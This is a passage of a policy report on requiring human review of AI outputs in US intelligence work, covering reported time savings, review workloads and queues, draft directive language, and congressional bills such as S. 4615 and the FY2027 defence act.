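National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the agencies' joint view of a major question, are at the other extreme. A 2004 Senate report, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, put a fast estimate at two to three weeks, a normal one at four to eight weeks, and a long one at two months or more. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* says that coordination between agencies and insistence on rigour can stretch the work to more than a year. An extra day for human review would lengthen an eight-week estimate by less than 2 percent.

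The agencies finished the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in three weeks. The official in charge told the Senate Intelligence Committee that estimates "normally" take months. Haste may have contributed to that estimate's errors, though more time would not necessarily have fixed them.

### How much time AI has saved

Most published figures on time savings come from the organisations that built or use the software, and most concern targeting or military planning rather than analysis.

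The older figures come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of Army exercises. An Army officer who led the work said AI had cut the time needed for a targeting decision from as much as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*.

The best-known result concerns staff numbers rather than time. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Her team interviewed project participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but did not run a controlled test. She compares exercises with a real war and doesn't report how many mistakes either cell made. Whitworth, CSIS and CSET have all repeated the comparison, which can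 make it look better confirmed than it is.

Whitworth gave newer figures in May 2025. In one exercise, a unit using NGA Maven cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. A simpler interface reduced the time to request a satellite image from 60 minutes to five. The NGA's tool for monitoring ports shortened data preparation by 90 percent, and a tool for maritime messages cut processing time by about 65 percent. These are the agency's own numbers, and he didn't explain how it measured them. The NSA has been even less specific. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up evaluations that now take days or weeks, according to Defense One.

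The Air Force has published more detailed comparisons from 2025 experiments in which people and software drew up battle plans. In one, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, nevertheless said the software was about as accurate as people.

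Checking all ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write their three plans. Checking only the three most promising would take six minutes and preserve more than half of the time saved. Reviewers must be more selective as the output grows. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes each, 6,000 solutions would take one person 200 hours to check.

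*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports better results from a later experiment. Software made plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for plans made by people. But this compares the best software with typical human performance, and people in the simulation had to add the effects of weather by hand. The Air Force also ran the experiment itself.

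None of these figures separates the time people spent checking from the rest of their time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, gave a rough idea of the split in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, saying analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Suppose a 100-hour job consists of 97 hours of gathering and three of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to ten hours, the job takes 13. Doubling the analysis time to allow for careful checking brings the total to 16 hours, about a sixth of the original. If Cukor is even roughly right, an agency could keep most of the time it saves while giving people longer to think. This doesn't hold for work such as sorting detections, where the software also replaces human judgment.

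### A queue of 10,000 outputs

Suppose an agency's software produces 10,000 outputs a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking everything would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. The agency could instead check the 500 outputs with the most serious potential consequences and a random 2 percent (190) of the other 9,500. Those 690 checks would take 23 hours, or about three shifts.

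Two minutes may be enough to look at a photograph, but not to read the reports behind a summary.

| Outputs checked each day | At two minutes each | At ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 333 hours (42 shifts) | 1,667 hours (208 shifts) |
| The gravest 500 and a random 190 | 23 hours (3 shifts) | 115 hours (14 shifts) |

The NGA's millions of detections a day are a much bigger problem. Checking two million of them at two minutes each would take more than 8,000 people, about half of the agency's staff. Even the selective scheme would need about 575 people.

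The saving depends on recognising the grave cases before anyone has checked them. This is fairly easy when an output is grave because of where it goes, such as a detection added to a target list or a name added to a watchlist. It is harder when an output is grave only in light of other information. Tidwell wrote that some signs of hostile Soviet intent became critical only as part of a pattern that only Washington could see. Field staff therefore had to send each sign urgently, even though many turned out to mean little. Similarly, a lorry leaving a depot may look routine until an analyst learns that lorries left two other depots that night.

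Suppose the software that picks the 500 outputs finds only 400 of the grave ones and fills the other 100 places with routine material. The 100 grave outputs it missed are then among the 9,500, and the random sample will catch about two of them each day. The other 98 go out unchecked. After a month, though, the sample will have caught about 60 grave outputs, enough to show that the software misses roughly one in five.

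The agency also needs more staff than the total hours suggest. One reviewer on duty around the clock, in shifts, has 24 hours a day to do 23 hours of work. If outputs arrive at random and every check takes exactly two minutes, a standard formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = *a* × *t*² / (2 × (1 − *u*))

Here *a* is the number of arrivals per minute (0.479), *t* is the length of a check in minutes (2), and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy (0.958). The average wait is 23 minutes, far too long for a CRITIC warning.

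If the reviewer always takes the most serious outputs first, those outputs wait about three minutes on average. The random sample then waits more than an hour, which does little harm because it is used to measure errors. With two reviewers on duty at all times, the average wait for all outputs falls below a minute, but each reviewer is idle about half the time, and the agency has to pay for that idle time.

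### Checking without holding everything back

Agencies can avoid the queue by releasing an output at once, labelled as unreviewed, and checking it afterwards. This suits warnings, but it fails when someone acts before the check. If an output flagging a launcher goes out at 9:00 and an analyst doesn't review it until 9:23, a commander may already have fired. If the label gave the expected time of the check, the commander could at least decide whether to wait.

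An agency can also recall faulty outputs by withdrawing them and alerting everyone who received them, though this can't undo a strike that has already happened. A recall requires a record of the recipients and of any later work that used the output. The source citations that ICD 206 requires make this easier for finished reports, but a chatbot's answer or a copied database entry may have no citations. If each output is used in three others, and each of those in three more, one false detection affects 12 further products after two steps. A recall that reaches only the original recipients leaves those 12 uncorrected.

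Officials could also approve a whole class of outputs in advance. After testing, they might let the software post launcher detections without individual checks if the detections come from clear daylight images of open ground. Under the 1958 warning system, officials similarly listed the categories of information that counted as critical, and field staff sent anything that fitted straight to Washington. The NGA's accreditation scheme is broader because it approves a model rather than a class of outputs. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of which NGA Maven uses.

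Class approval can let the same mistake through thousands of times if conditions change after the tests. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that one of Maven's algorithms performed worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. They noticed because they were using the results. If an approved class of detections goes straight into a database, there may be nobody using them who would notice a problem, so the agency would still need to check a random sample. In the example above, the 190 random checks take a little over six hours a day, less than one person's shift.

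## What a directive would have to specify, and who could make it last

The time figures support a rule under which people check a small number of high-stakes outputs and a sample of the rest, while urgent warnings can go out early. The rule would have to specify which outputs need review, who must review them, and what the reviewer must do. Congress has been working on a similar problem for weapons, and its drafts are useful models.

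### The Senate committee's rules for weapons

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 in June 2026. The bill would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, along with testing requirements, prohibited uses and standards for human judgment, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Liang reports, adds conditions that make it more specific. These include human supervision, a way to stop the system, fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, targeting records, and a repository of failures and near misses.

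Most of this carries over to the launcher detector. Someone watches the flags and can stop the software from posting them, and sees each flag's confidence score and how many recent flags were false. The record shows the image, the model version and who looked at the image. A near miss would be a mistaken launcher flag that an analyst removed before anyone acted on it. Manual control is harder to arrange, because an agency that has let its linguists go, for example, can't return to translating by hand.

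The conditions don't include approval of each attack, and the same provision urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. That combination may explain why the provision won support. It mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and borrows from Senator Kelly's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text.

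### Which outputs and which uses

An intelligence directive would need a definition of what it covers. One possibility is:

> "AI output" means any detection, translation, summary, assessment or database record that an AI system produces or materially changes, and that people outside the team using the system can see or act on.

This would exclude an analyst's own searches but cover a flag that software posts automatically. It would also cover a summary from a free public chatbot once the analyst shared it, although ICD 505 exempts such tools from most of its rules.

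Narrower definitions would exclude many products and tools. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would put analytic standards into law for "all-source" products, which it defines as those using multiple types of intelligence. That definition would not cover a single translated intercept or a report based only on satellite images. The bill's definition of an AI agent excludes systems that only give a person information or advice, which include much of the software analysts use.

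The next choice is what each use requires. The evidence on errors and time suggests three levels:

| Use of the AI output | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposing a target for lethal force; putting a person on a watchlist or under surveillance; supporting a key judgment for the President | A reviewer approves the output before the agency relies on it |
| Posting detections or translations to shared databases; sending routine machine-written reports; sending urgent warnings | No prior approval, but monitoring, random checks and a named person who can stop the system |
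| An analyst's own searching, sorting and summarising | The existing power to reject the result |

Canada has a civilian precedent for basing human review on a decision's consequences. As first issued in 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making let software make lower-impact decisions alone but required a person to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. The directive excluded national security systems, so it is not a precedent for using this approach in intelligence.

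The directive would have to define when an agency "relies on" AI output. The 2024 White House framework applied its safeguards when AI output was a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could avoid that test by adding a report from a human source and calling the AI output secondary. S. 4615 would examine AI used to "inform" lethal targeting, a term broad enough to cover an AI-written weather summary. The House defence bill's phrase "materially influence" is a reasonable compromise if the directive explains that it covers any output whose absence or error might have changed the agency's decision.

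The duty to check should also apply when an output's use changes. A flag might sit unchecked in a database for a month, doing no harm, until a targeting analyst wants to use it, and someone would have to check it then. But the DNI has no authority over a military planner who takes the flag straight from the database. The Pentagon would need a matching rule, or the intelligence agencies would have to keep unchecked flags out of the data they send to targeting staff.

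### What counts as a review

A signature is easy to require and easy to give without looking, so the directive would have to describe the work behind it:

A directive would have to require the reviewer to open the image, recording or reports on which the AI output depends, and to write down a decision and the evidence for it. It would also have to require the agency to give the reviewer the time and training to do this, and the authority to reject the output.

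The meaning of "open" is simple for a photograph, but an assessment may cite 200 reports. In that case, the reviewer could open the ones whose removal would change the main judgment. Software can record whether someone opened a file, but not whether they paid attention.

The reviewer's written reason is a better sign of careful review. An auditor would learn nothing from "confirmed," but a second analyst could check "launch rail visible, vehicle absent from last week's image." Reviewers should also give a specific reason when they overrule the software, since they can replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

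A fixed minimum review time per case would not work, because two minutes may be plenty for a photograph of a truck and far too little for a paper on a leader's intentions. The agency could limit the caseload instead. To set the limit, it would plant known errors and find the largest daily caseload at which reviewers still caught an acceptable share of them. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer can finish at most 48 in an eight-hour shift.

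The test would also show who is qualified. An analyst who doesn't know the language can't approve a translation, whatever her rank, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the detector may add more mistakes than he removes.

### Overrides and records

ICD 505 lets staff reject AI findings "when appropriate". A new directive could drop those two words for the uses that need approval. It could also require a manager who releases an output over a reviewer's refusal to sign a written explanation. The manager might be right to release it, but the signature would show the agency who made the decision.

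Readers need to be able to ask how a report was checked, but they shouldn't be able to rewrite it. If a general doubts a report of a launcher, for example, the directive could entitle him to a prompt answer about whether anyone had opened the image.

A log would record each output, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the correct answer if the agency later learns it. Auditors could then count how often reviewers overruled the software and how often they were right to. The log, like any list of the detector's weaknesses, would have to stay secret.

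Managers could also misuse the log. S. 4615 would have agencies use measures of compliance with analytic standards to evaluate individual staff. If an agency also judged analysts by their override rate, they would learn to produce the rate it wanted. The accuracy of their decisions on planted errors would be a fairer measure.

The weapons bill is a better model for handling incidents than the intelligence bill. The intelligence bill, S. 4615, would require a process for tracking "compromises to the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. This is computer security language, which would cover an intruder altering the detector but probably not an untampered detector mistaking a lorry for a launcher. The Armed Services Committee's repository would cover that mistake because it includes failures and near misses.

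S. 4615 is stronger on AI agents. The DNI would have to evaluate whether an agent's actions can be traced to the cleared person it is acting for. Before issuing guidance, the DNI would also have to consider requiring logs of agents' actions and ways to reverse unauthorised ones. Other departments could not use the intelligence agencies' information in agents until the evaluation was complete.

### Labels for readers

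A label that says only "AI-generated" doesn't tell a commander whether to trust the report. A more useful one would be:

> AI detected this object. No analyst has opened the image. In recent checks, one in five similar detections was false. Review is expected by 09:23.

ICD 505 lets an agency omit its AI notice for operational or security reasons. Those reasons may justify hiding the name of a model or the satellite that took an image, but they rarely justify hiding from a cleared reader that nobody checked the result. A human-in-the-loop directive could let agencies omit such technical details but require them to tell cleared readers when a result is unchecked.

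The label also has to stay with the detection when an analyst pastes it into another report, or readers could see the claim without the warning. S. 4615 would only order a study of whether agencies should identify AI-generated information and how to preserve that identification through later stages of intelligence work. A directive could go further by requiring shared databases to store the review status in a separate field that users can't delete.

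### Emergencies and waivers

An emergency clause should let a warning out without letting the agency forget about it:

> If delay could lead to deaths, an agency may send an unreviewed output with a warning label. Review must begin at once, and every recipient must receive the result.

The clause would allow an agency to report a possible missile launch before anyone has reviewed it. It should not allow an agency to keep a traveller on a watchlist indefinitely without review, so an emergency listing could expire after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer confirmed it. For a strike, the directive could let the agency send the target's location unreviewed, but it would leave the commander to decide whether the danger of waiting justified firing without a review.

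Waivers are for longer gaps in review, such as those caused by a shortage of linguists. Under ICD 505, agencies can waive minimum risk practices themselves and report the waiver afterwards. A stricter clause would let only the head of an agency waive review, for one named system and use, for at most 90 days. The agency would have to notify the DNI beforehand, and the DNI could refuse. No waiver would cover the log or the label, because people would need them to find out what happened while review was waived.

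Each year the DNI could publish the number of approvals, refusals, emergency releases, waivers and human reviewers. Totals for the whole intelligence community would reveal little about any one satellite or source.

### Three cases

Suppose an intercepted phone call seems to contain an order to fuel launchers. The translation enters a shared database without approval, labelled as a machine translation, and an analyst searching for "launcher" finds it at once. She can send a warning under the emergency clause. But before her agency uses the call to propose a strike, a linguist who knows the dialect has to listen to the recording, because the speaker may have said "lorries". This check takes a few minutes and isn't required for the millions of other calls.

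The NGA's software then produces a report that launchers have appeared at three sites. Under the draft, the report can still go out without human review if it is labeled to show that nobody has checked the images. The agency checks a random sample of such reports, and if too many are false, the system may no longer publish without review. An analyst must open all three photographs before the NGA proposes any of the sites as a target. The analytic standards in S. 4615 would not apply to the report because it uses only one type of intelligence.

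The last case is an assessment for the President that the country is preparing to attack. An AI assistant has drafted it from the call, the images and 60 other reports. The responsible analyst has to open the sources that the main judgment depends on, consider whether the country might be bluffing, and record why she accepts or changes the draft. Having a colleague edit the prose would not count as this review. If the briefing is in an hour and she has checked only half of the important sources, she can remove the unsupported judgments or tell the President which ones are provisional.

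S. 4615 would require all-source products to include a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, but it exempts the President's Daily Brief and anything under 300 words. The standards themselves would still apply to the brief. The exemption presumably keeps the brief short, but the President would get less explanation than a mid-level official reading a longer paper. The agency could keep the explanation in a file that the briefer brings along.

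### Amendment, directive, memorandum or law

The quickest route is for the intelligence community's chief AI officer to add human review to the minimum risk practices under ODNI's ICD 505. That would require consulting the agencies' own chief AI officers, but not the DNI's signature. However, agencies could then waive the requirement themselves.

| Route | What it could cover | Who could undo it |
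|---|---|---|
| New minimum practice under ICD 505 | AI in the 18 intelligence organisations | The chief AI officer; each agency could also waive it for itself |
| Amendment to ICD 505 | The same, including raw output | A later DNI |
| Amendment to ICD 203 | Finished intelligence | A later DNI |
| New directive | Whatever the DNI includes, within the 18 organisations | A later DNI |
| Presidential memorandum | The intelligence agencies and the rest of the Pentagon | A later president |
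| Statute | Whatever Congress includes | Only a new law, unless a court strikes it down |

Amending ICD 505 looks better than writing a new directive. ICD 505 already gives staff the power to review and reject findings, and ODNI could make that review mandatory for certain uses. The waiver clause doesn't apply to that part of ICD 505. ICD 203 would need only a cross-reference, since it can't cover detections and translations. A separate directive would have room for all the details, but analysts would have to reconcile it with both ICD 505 and ICD 203.

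ODNI may have to reopen ICD 505 anyway, because S. 4615 would repeal the legal basis for the intelligence community's chief data officer, who sets the standards for documenting training data under ICD 505.

A presidential memorandum could cover both the NGA and the targeting staff, because the President commands both. But the most recent one with safeguards for AI analysis, NSM-25, lasted just over 19 months.

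In August 2024, five months before ICD 505 came out, the intelligence community's AI chief, John Beieler, said the rules were meant to hold up whoever won the presidency (The Washington Times, 2024). The directive did survive the change of president, at least on paper, but the White House framework it borrowed from did not. A review requirement written out in full would therefore be safer than one that relies on another document.

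Limits in suppliers' contracts are weaker still. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. A supplier's terms can restrain an agency only while the agency is unwilling to switch suppliers. Nguyen thinks the dispute did not settle who has the authority to set such limits, and argues that it belongs with Congress. Agencies could still use contracts to support a review rule by demanding the logs, source links and version numbers that reviewers need.

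A statute would last longest, but Congress would have trouble keeping detailed instructions for reviewers up to date. It could instead require the DNI to maintain a rule on human review for the most serious uses and leave the method to a directive. That requirement would fit naturally in the existing law on the DNI's AI policies, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. Congress took a similar approach with the 2004 law that led to ICD 203.

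S. 4615 would require reports to Congress on "high-impact" uses of AI, as executive branch policies define them, so a president could shrink that category without asking Congress. A law that named targeting, watchlists and surveillance would be harder to narrow.

### What Congress has asked for so far

In the defence law of December 2023, Congress required the DNI to brief the intelligence and appropriations committees on whether ICD 203, ICD 206 and related directives gave analysts enough guidance on using AI tools, citing them and telling readers about them. The provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*, set a deadline of 120 days, which fell on 20 April 2024. The DNI had to either explain why the directives were sufficient or provide a plan and timetable for changing them.

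The answer doesn't appear to be public. ODNI issued its standard on citing open sources that December and ICD 505 the next month, which suggests it saw gaps, though it may have planned both anyway. The law's question covered guidance and disclosure, but not whether anyone had to check the output.

Within 180 days of becoming law, S. 4615 would require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees how much autonomy AI tools have in lethal targeting and whether human review of their output "is required to be conducted prior to dissemination". The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, would study how advanced models could cause targeting errors and propose ways to catch them. The report to the committees would be unclassified, but the DNI could put the important answers in a classified annex. The bill would let the DNI decide which policies to change.

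The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version on 20 July. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the secrecy of intelligence work gave Congress a "heightened responsibility" for rigorous oversight (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give its inspector general new powers. ICD 505 already provides for such an officer, but a law would stop a later DNI from abolishing the post.

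The two defence bills differ in a similar way. The Senate committee's version would put standards for human judgment into law. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, the House version would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons and write guidelines for AI that influences decisions to use force. The House version would cover more of the analysis that precedes those decisions, but it would leave more of the rules' content to the Pentagon.

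By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a text that *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Marcia Smith, 2026) called the final version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) instead reported that both chambers had released versions that day.

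The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act as one of its nine divisions. Some intelligence provisions will therefore probably become law with the defence bill, but the AI sections of S. 4615 and the Senate's weapons standards may not have survived the negotiations. On 8 December the text was still a bill, and its number was still blank.

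### Checking compliance in secret

Outsiders can't inspect a classified review, so someone with access has to do it for them. The inspector general could draw 200 approvals at random from the log, open the photographs and recordings the reviewers were supposed to check, and see whether the reviewers' reasons matched the evidence. If 30 showed no sign that anyone had opened the source, the same would probably be true of 11 to 21 percent of all approvals. The inspector general could publish that figure without describing any target.

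Congress can also act in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the bill's classified schedule of spending has the status of public law, and that under Senate rules any senator may ask to see it. Congress could use such a schedule to pay for reviewers or to withhold money from a system that failed an audit.

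Staff will often be the first to know when a review has become a formality. ICD 505 already requires agencies to have procedures for reporting the misuse of AI, anonymously where appropriate. A new directive could make clear that approving outputs without looking at the evidence, or pressing others to do so, counts as misuse.

The published totals would let people without security clearances roughly check whether reviewers had enough time to read the reports. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day for 220 days have about 10.6 million minutes between them. If their agency reported five million approvals that year, each one took about two minutes on average.
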